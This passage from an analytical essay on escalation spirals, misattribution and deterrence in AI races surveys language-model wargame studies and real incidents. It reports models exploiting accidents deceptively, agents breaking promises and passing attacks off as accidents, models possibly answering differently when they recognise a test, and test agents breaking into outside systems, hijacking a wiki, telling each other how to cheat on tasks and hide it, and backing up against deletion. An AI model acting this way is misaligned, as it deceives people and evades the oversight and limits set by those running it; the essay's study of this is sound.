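Attribution is harder to study this way, but some experiments come close. *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* documents three survey experiments, the first with 954 people, on attackers who deny what they have plainly done. Even an unconvincing denial reduced public demand for escalation, partly by making people less certain. Such a denial could give a victim an excuse to stop, but it could also help a saboteur who wants to try again. The experiments varied what the attacker said but not the forensic evidence, so they don't test whether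 people have anything like the 75% threshold in the example from Baliga and colleagues.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can play the same roles far more cheaply than people. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat (all now several generations old), led invented nations while another model described the consequences of each move. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

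*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, it assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into 30 options, each with a score hidden from the models.

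| Options | Number | Score | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw from forward outposts |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their pre-crisis positions |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Comprehensive sanctions |
| Nuclear signals and threats | 4 | 125 to 350 | A nuclear test as a demonstration |
| First nuclear strike | 1 | 450 | A tactical strike on a military target |
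| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | An attack on the capital and other cities |

Once a model chose an action scored at 125 or more, an accident could replace the chosen action with one up to three rungs higher. The probability was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents, about 7% of all moves.

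In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher, and in 76% at least one side reached 850, a threat to destroy the other's cities. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which an accident escalated to strategic nuclear war.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but their mildest choice was a return to the start, which they made 45 times, or in 6.9% of moves. Nuclear weapons also did little to make opponents de-escalate. Payne gives two figures for how often an action at 450 or above had this effect, 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix.

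The 95% figure may overstate actual nuclear use, because two of the options above 450 are threats. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the same percentage as threats of nuclear strikes. The figure also counts games, not moves, and an average game had about 31 moves. If each move had a 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 80% of 31-move games would contain at least one. According to the LessWrong post, the most aggressive model reached that level in at most 11% of its moves.

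Some models planned to exploit their accidents, although they could have admitted them in their next public statement. After one accident, Gemini wrote, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception", referring to its opponent's probable belief that it was more reckless than it was. This is the opposite of contrition, but it made sense in these games, because the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. One side's gain was the other's loss, so two models that both held back gained no territory by doing so. Payne's games are therefore close to the race in which only the lead counts, where no reply is both strong enough to deter and mild enough to let the effects of mistakes die out. Anyone playing to win under those rules would have had reason to escalate.

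### Repeated games with errors

Researchers have also had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which does reward mutual restraint. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 comparison of six model families found GPT-4 particularly unforgiving. After a single defection, it defected for the rest of the game. Such permanent punishment works only if nobody makes a mistake. In another set of tournaments from 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile ones, which greatly lowered their scores.

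Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four newer models to write whole strategies instead of choosing single moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In a simulated population of 12 players, four of each type, higher scorers spread until one type took over. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over with the standard prompt. If all types were equally good, it would do so 33% of the time.

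| Model that wrote the strategies | No errors | One move in ten reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% |

Errors helped the aggressive strategies in every case, as expected if the cooperative strategies punish accidents. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much. When the prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies won 24% of the time even without errors.

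Messages can help models recover from errors. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma 3 12B play 30 rounds with one move in ten reversed. In one game without messages, an agent attacked in round 6 to probe its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step with each other, and by round 20 both had permanently given up on cooperation. When agents could send messages, the chance that an ordinary agent would return to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. But agents instructed to deceive used messages to promise cooperation, and broke 84% of those promises. Some passed off deliberate attacks as accidents, so an agent that forgives whenever its opponent apologizes can be exploited.

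*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studies fear of attack rather than retaliation. In each period, its agents could attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Early war was common, and adding a third agent raised the share of games that went to war to 81.3%. Early war still occurred when the agents could talk.

### One-off safety dilemmas

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dangerous situations that GPT-5.1 wrote to fit simple games. In one situation, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Across all the games, the models failed to choose what was best for both sides together 39% of the time. The table gives the share of good choices in the three games closest to deterrence.

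| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 64% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 55% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 85% | 36% |
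| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 38% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

Defecting is the textbook answer to a one-period prisoner's dilemma, so a low score in the first column is not exactly a mistake. Grok nearly always defected. Low scores in the Stag Hunt are more worrying, because restraint is the best reply to restraint in that game. GPT-5.2 chose restraint only 31% of the time, much as a frightened state in the security dilemma would. Cobben and colleagues also changed the games and found that mediation helped most, with improvements of up to 31%. Each game is a single decision, so these results don't show how the models would respond to an attack.

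### How much the prompt decides

The obvious criticism of these simulations is that the designer has written the result into the prompt. Payne's scenarios are not neutral. One includes the warning that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and another that backing down will lead allies to defect. The LessWrong post objects mainly to the accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive. Theory supports that objection, since one-sided accidents eventually lock two tit-for-tat players into mutual attack. In real conflicts, operations also fail and victims fail to notice attacks, but Payne's games had no equivalent.

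Payne replies that the same prompts led to very different games. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities in a game of 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, so the prompt did not fully determine how the games went. But the best evidence for the critics also comes from GPT-5.2. Its average action scored 78 in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one, and its record against the other models rose from no wins in four games to six in eight. Theory predicts a change in this direction, because a shorter future should make restraint less attractive. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, and Payne accepts that the two effects can't be fully separated.

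*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects directly by putting 76 escalation scenarios, in several versions, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. The scenarios had no opponent and no territory to win. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and threatened it in 8% to 22%. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the combined rate of nuclear threats and use by at most 8.3 percentage points, with the largest increase in DeepSeek. Changing the country had a larger effect, with an average rate of 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. This difference could reflect either prejudice or the two countries' actual doctrines.

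Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found some models far less likely to recommend a strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a crisis over Greenland, an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that models may answer differently when they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues found signs of such awareness in only 0.34% of the reasoning they checked, but this kind of check can detect only awareness that a model writes down.

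Defenders of the simulations answer that armed forces already use such models. Rivera and colleagues cite a news report that the Pentagon was testing five of them for military planning in 2023, and King's College London says that militaries increasingly experiment with AI for analysis and wargaming. This is a good reason to test the models, but it doesn't show that any particular test measured the right thing. A game that awards points for territory, for example, differs from an officer's request to assess a suspicious outage. Sensitivity to the prompt makes it hard to tell what a model is "really" like, but it is a useful finding for a government that relies on one, because a frightened official's prompt will reflect that fear.

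The most useful result for such a government may be how often the answers varied. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might have been different.

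## Case histories of sabotage, false flags and false alarms

Officials facing real sabotage, unlike the designer of a wargame, don't start out knowing who attacked or why. Finding out has sometimes taken several years, and in some cases they first suspected the wrong country.

### Stuxnet and a late reply

When the Stuxnet worm damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, the Iranians at first blamed faulty parts and their own staff, so they had nobody to retaliate against. They replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. A Belarusian security company found the worm in June 2010, and that November President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were responsible. Neither government has officially confirmed this.

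Two operations attributed to Iran followed. According to an American indictment made public in 2016, hackers working for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) flooded the websites of 46 companies, mostly banks, with traffic between late 2011 and mid-2013. In August 2012, an attack wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company.

Many accounts treat both as revenge for Stuxnet, but Iran may have been responding to something else. In April 2012 somebody wiped computers at Iran's oil ministry, and new sanctions were cutting Iranian oil exports. The Aramco attack resembles the April attack more closely than it resembles Stuxnet. It came four months after the April attack and about two years after Stuxnet. The groups that claimed the operations gave other reasons, including an anti-Islamic film. Without knowing which attack Iran was answering, nobody can say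 whether its reply was larger or smaller than the provocation.

Aramco had not attacked Iran either. The response-ratio model assumes that a government retaliates against the state it blames, but Iran may have chosen an easier target among its enemy's partners. The United States replied to the attacks on its banks with the criminal charges and, in September 2017, with Treasury sanctions on the accused hackers.

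### Data centres in the Gulf and Tehran

Iran hit its neighbours again in March 2026, this time with drones and during an open war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain among Iran's first targets for retaliation after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February. According to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, first said only that "objects" had hit a building in the UAE, and confirmed a day later that they were drones.

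| Date in 2026 | Reported event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| 1 March | Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a third in Bahrain suffers damage |
| 11 March | A missile hits a building of the state-owned Bank Sepah in Tehran, and Iran threatens American and Israeli banks in the region |
| 13 March | A drone does minor damage in Dubai's financial centre |
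| 31 March | Iran threatens American technology companies |
| 1–2 April | Iran reportedly hits an Amazon site in Bahrain, and claims to have hit an Oracle site in Dubai |
| 21 July | Iran claims a missile strike on Amazon in Bahrain, in reply to American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant |

Going by these dates, Iran struck data centres ten days before anyone struck the one in Tehran. But Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites an earlier claim by the nonprofit Holistic Resilience that American and Israeli strikes had hit at least two data centres in Tehran. If that is right, and those strikes came on the first day of the war, Iran was the second to hit such a target.

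Accounts also differ on what the 11 March missile destroyed. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* describes a data centre and says American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) says the building housed a digital security centre, Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) calls the building administrative, and IranWire calls it a branch. The difference affects what would count as a reply in kind. Whoever fired the missile may have been aiming at computers, but Iran's military command treated it as an attack on a bank, said it now had a "free hand", and threatened other banks.

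### Was the Bahrain site a target?

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that drones "directly struck" its two sites in the UAE, and that a strike near its Bahrain site damaged its infrastructure. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, attributes the Bahrain damage to debris. It considers the UAE strikes very probably deliberate, because Iranian drones had been fairly accurate and a data centre is a large target.

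*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency disagreed, saying Iran had targeted the Bahrain site on purpose to find out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS would not comment. Fars's account is hard to reconcile with an IRGC statement, reported by China Daily (2026), that claimed another strike on Amazon in Bahrain on 2 April and called it the IRGC's "first action" against American and Israeli "espionage" firms in the region.

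Most likely, the March damage was incidental and Iran took credit for it afterwards. But a drone aimed at the site that missed would have left the same damage, so the question remains open. Either way, a government can't rely on a confession to tell an attack from an accident. The usual worry is that an attacker will deny responsibility, but during a war it may prefer to look deliberate and capable.

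RUSI also leaves open whether Iran's leaders or a more junior commander chose the data centres as targets. It considers the answer largely irrelevant to the strategy behind such strikes. The answer is more important for a model of spirals, because a strike the leaders did not intend would be an execution error.

The July strike suggests that an exchange can also continue through announced replies that do the enemy little further harm. BTW Media notes that the AWS Bahrain region was already out of service when the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed it. Amazon has not confirmed the strike, although Drecksler (2026), in *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*, writes that Bloomberg found damage at two sites in satellite images. All these strikes were part of a war that had begun for other reasons, so they are poor evidence on whether an attack on a data centre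 would start one.

### Blaming the wrong country

In the next three incidents, the first suspect was innocent.

| Incident | First suspect | Actual source | Time to correction | Retaliation against the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Three teenagers | About three weeks | None |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea | Russian military intelligence | Two weeks to a month | None |
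| Missile in Poland, 2022 | Russia | Probably Ukrainian air defence | About a day | None |

In February 1998, while the United States was sending forces to the Gulf for possible air strikes on Iraq over weapons inspections, intrusions that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi began in American military networks. Investigators called them Solar Sunrise. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton that they might be the first shots of a cyberwar, possibly fired by Iraq. The forensic evidence alone was weak. Iraq looked guilty mainly because it had a motive that month, and the same intrusions a year earlier would have been much weaker evidence against it. The intruders turned out to be teenagers, and American agents searched the homes of two of them, in California, on 25 February.

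The Olympic Destroyer malware disrupted the website, ticketing and wireless network of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. The organisers restored their systems by the next morning. Some analysts saw similarities to North Korean code, and others saw Chinese or Russian features. About two weeks later, the *Washington Post* quoted American officials who blamed Russian military intelligence. In March the security company Kaspersky showed that the strongest clue pointing to North Korea was a forgery. The United States charged Russian officers in October 2020.

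South Korea's restraint was partly luck. Athletes from the two Koreas had marched together at the ceremony, and the South Korean government had good reason to avoid a quarrel with the North. A year earlier, amid missile tests, it might have been readier to believe the same forged clue. Russia's own team had been barred from competing under the Russian flag because of doping, so a wish for revenge without punishment is enough to explain what Russia did. Nothing suggests that it was trying to start a catalytic war between the Koreas.

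On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing about ninety missiles at Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. The Associated Press quoted an American intelligence official as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member. Ukraine's President Zelensky called the strike a Russian attack on collective security, and Poland raised the readiness of some of its forces. Within hours, President Biden said that the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably gone astray. If so, an execution error by Ukraine was initially misattributed to Russia.

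Ukraine at first rejected the finding, but Poland and its allies did not need Ukraine to accept it because they had their own radar data and wreckage. Victims of software sabotage seldom have anything comparable to a radar track, which may explain why the two computer cases took weeks to correct and the missile case took a day.

### A false alarm written with AI

Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (September 2026) described an error that American officials caught much later in the process. During the war with Iran that spring, a report had circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

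In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

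CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not comment. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about what China would have done. The claim that the operation nearly went ahead is better supported, because it concerns events the sources were in a position to know about.

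The format seems to have done as much harm as the chatbot's mistake. Officers are used to trusting a standard report because people have normally checked its claims. Here the second use of AI made the claim look like part of a checked report, although nobody had checked it. According to Schuler, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single shared standard for verifying AI-generated information.

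China had nothing to reply to, because nobody boarded the ship. If the boarding had gone ahead and the cargo had been harmless, the Chinese government would have seen an unprovoked seizure by armed men. Chinese analysts responded mildly to the news. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quotes them calling for China and the US to work together on AI safety. They were commenting months later on an operation that never took place, so their calm is weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted that night.

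### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems, a kind of execution error in which the software itself was pursuing a goal. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins at other companies during testing. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment found that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

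The Australian case is the closest to an incident between states, because the OpenAI agent entered a government system. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the intrusion happened in June but that Australia's government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia, a US ally, responded politically. A rival that discovered the intrusion itself in July would have had two months to respond before receiving any explanation.

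China's Ministry of State Security published an article in September about a group of OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). The agents posted more than 10,000 messages there, many of them advice to one another on how to cheat at their test tasks and hide what they were doing. When the administrators deleted pages, some agents warned the others and some created backups.

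The ministry treated this as a failure to control AI and did not accuse the United States of an attack. That is mildly encouraging, but the victim was a German hobby site and the story was already public. It also criticised the delay, saying the companies involved had noticed the abnormal activity within weeks but issued no specific public warning. If the agents had been in a Chinese ministry's network, the same silence could easily have looked like a cover-up.

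Such agents also make a traditional clue less reliable. Investigators have often taken persistence and an organised response to countermeasures as signs that people were directing an intrusion. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that an intrusion is a rival's operation and a 70% chance that it is an accident. It then sees these signs, which appear in 90% of state operations. If they appeared in only 10% of accidents, as might be true of ordinary malware that had spread too far, the chance of a state operation would rise to 79%. If the accidents are stray agents and 80% of them show the signs, it rises only to 33%. A government that still assumed the 10% figure would therefore pass the 75% threshold used earlier for retaliation, when it should have thought an accident twice as likely as a state operation.

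An honest explanation may not help much. "Our model thought it was in a test" was true of Anthropic's incidents, but it would also be a convenient excuse for a state after a deliberate attack. A rival could check it only by seeing the laboratory's records, which a laboratory in a race would be reluctant to share.

### The suspected breach of American agencies

On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported intrusions into American government systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) adds the Agriculture Department and describes the hacking tool as open-source. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, calls the tool Artex. Neither the White House nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters, and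 Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

The attribution rests on unnamed officials, and the newspaper wrote that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible". Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes that wording but leaves the doubt out of its headline. An open-source tool is also weak evidence of who carried out the breach, since anyone can use it, though the officials may have better unpublished evidence. By 5 December there was no report of an American reply. Reuters described the breach as part of a pattern of espionage, and nobody has reported sabotage.

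### Spirals that leave no record

In these cases, Iraq, North Korea and Russia suffered no retaliation after the wrong accusations, nor did China after the false report about its ship. Four cases are very few. Even in a random sample, if governments retaliated after half of all such mistakes, four cases without retaliation would occur one time in sixteen.

The cases in this section are not a random sample, because each is an error that somebody corrected in public. If a government blames the wrong state, attacks it and never finds out, historians will count the case as ordinary retaliation. Suppose governments wrongly blame a rival 100 times and retaliate in 30 of those cases. Suppose also that 40% of the mistakes that didn't lead to retaliation become known, but only 10% of those that did, since a government that has retaliated has little wish to discover that it was wrong. The public record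 would then contain 28 mistakes without retaliation and 3 with it, and retaliation would seem to follow about 10% of mistakes instead of 30%.

The historical record can also overstate how often mistakes lead to retaliation. Historians study a mistaken attack for decades if it leads to open war, while a duty officer who dismisses a false alarm may not even write it down. If 50% of the mistakes that led to retaliation became known, but only 5% of the others, a true retaliation rate of about 30% would appear to be about 80%. The record is more likely to understate retaliation for covert sabotage and overstate it for missiles and ships.

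The public also learns about averted and secret spirals in different ways. An averted spiral produces an alarm but no damage, so the public usually hears about it from people who were there, as with the Chinese ship. When a spiral is secret, the victim may have recorded the damage as a run of bad luck, and the explanation may come only years later, as with Fast16. Two governments could be attacking each other's training runs now, and the only public evidence might be delayed models and a few engineers who can't explain the delays.

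At least one false alarm led to retaliation. On 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them, and President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam the same day. A study that the National Security Agency released in 2005 concluded that no attack had taken place that night. Johnson's officials had drafted a resolution authorising force months before, so the false alarm may have been more an occasion for using force than a reason for it. The alarm was also easy to believe because North Vietnamese boats had attacked one of the destroyers two days earlier.

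## Applying the models to states racing to build advanced AI

The false alarms in those histories concerned attacks. Under MAIM a state could also attack because of a false alarm about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for the arrangement in roughly these steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, everyone might die.
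2. Rivals would therefore see a project nearing that point as a threat to their survival, however well it was going.
3. They can find such a project by spying and disable it fairly easily, because it needs huge data centres that missiles can reach and hackers can enter.
4. They would rather disable it than wait.
5. A state that expects this will not make the bid.

The means of attack form a ladder with thresholds between the steps.

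| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to assets unrelated to AI |

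Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to know this ladder so that neither misreads an attack. They also point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. These two ideas conflict, because if engineers blame covert sabotage on a bad chip, the rival gets no warning and may first learn that it has crossed a line when the overt attacks begin.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reduces the argument to three claims, with the United States as leader and China as saboteur. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone (70% likely), China will then attack American AI projects (60%), and the United States will back down (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that this dynamic delays superintelligence by at least six months. The result is sensitive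 to the guesses, ranging from 15% if all three are ten points lower to 39% if they are ten points higher.

### Prevention instead of punishment

A state playing tit-for-tat threatens to attack whoever attacks it, but under MAIM it threatens to attack a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, even if the rival has attacked nobody. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics who had judged MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, stressing that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution.

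This changes the arithmetic. Let *V* be the value of a successful bid, *k* what the bid costs, and *s* the chance that sabotage stops it. Bidding is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *k*, so the threat deters when

$$s > 1 - \frac{k}{V}$$

The continuation probability *w* has dropped out because prevention, unlike punishment, doesn't depend on future rounds. This is a real advantage, since prevention works as well in the last month of a race as in the first. But the threat has to be very reliable. If the prize is worth 100 and the bid costs 10, sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it attacked, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even then, because the bidder has to spend heavily on protection,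 which reveals its intentions. Protection that raised the cost of the bid, *k*, to 30 would lower the required success rate to 70%, though it would presumably also make sabotage less likely to succeed.

Attribution is still a problem under MAIM. The saboteur knows whose project it is hitting, but the victim has to work out who hit it, and will probably want to retaliate. The two states will also disagree about who started the conflict, because the victim will see the sabotage as an unprovoked first strike and the saboteur will see the research as the provocation. Contrite tit-for-tat would therefore lead to a feud even without an accident or a misreading.

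A state can also attack by mistake because it misreads ordinary research as a bid for dominance. Suppose each side makes this error once in twenty periods, and wrongly thinks it has suffered an attack just as often. The added error doubles the rate of unprovoked attacks from 0.05 to 0.1 per period. With a response ratio of 0.9, the level of hostility that these errors sustain doubles from 0.5 to 1.

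### Can a rival see the bid?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead, and trigger sabotage of what was really a national cloud-computing scheme. Or they might miss a new model architecture, because better algorithms are not visible from outside the way chips and data centres are. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said they were surprised.

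*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, adds that there may never be a single step that appears to justify an attack. A model built to write software will also be better at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. Abecassis also finds the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win a state the right to inspect its rival's projects, but without inspections the state cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

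Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human researchers involved, is a usable red line. They add that a red line can deter without being exact. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis notes that others think it could move too fast for any response.

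Whether a rival can stop a recursion depends on how long the recursion takes. If the rival needs two months to notice it, one to confirm it and one to prepare an attack, it can stop a recursion that takes six months but not one that takes three. The start may also be hard to spot. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, so the last human researcher could drop out of the process with little outward change.

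Poor visibility can also produce what AI Frontiers calls a preemptive spiral. Each side expects the other to attack if it believes a breakthrough is near, so it decides to attack first. The governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model arm for much the same reason. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. It would, but MAIM gives each side more reason to expect an attack because it makes progress grounds for one. Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can count. The drawback is that everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

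### Would sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

Developers keep saved copies of a model, so corrupting a training run usually sets them back some weeks but doesn't end the project. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed both, but no amount of hacking or bombing halted development. Although a few exercises prove little, the pattern is plausible. If it holds, mutual sabotage would lengthen the leader's lead. For example, if both sides slow by a fifth, a follower that is six months behind needs seven and a half months to reach the point where the leader now stands.

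*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND critic, goes further, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think much less would be enough. The hardware is in a few enormous sites, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These writers may have different tasks in mind. Stopping one project this year is much easier than destroying a country's capacity to start another.

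If sabotage only delays a rival's bid, the saboteur has to threaten something worse. Abecassis warns that MAIM would then shift from denying the rival its goal to punishing it with wider attacks, which is more likely to escalate. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add that the rival can also deter the sabotage. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to that. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that a vague red line can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid. But MAIM's own escalation ladder includes power plants as targets, so if the warnings protect the grid, they also protect those plants from sabotage under MAIM.

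Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival's, which would put the most dangerous moment after the point at which MAIM is supposed to have worked. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They make an exception for when a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, because leaders might then run risks like those of the Cuban Missile Crisis. These arguments about war are not evidence against the small, deniable attacks that the stability–instability paradox predicts.

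### When a worse disaster does not slow the race

A shared fear of catastrophe might be expected to restrain both sides without any sabotage. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it will not. Two states each decide when to deploy a powerful AI worth *V* to whoever deploys first. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and otherwise both states lose *D*. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

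$$\text{leader: } \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

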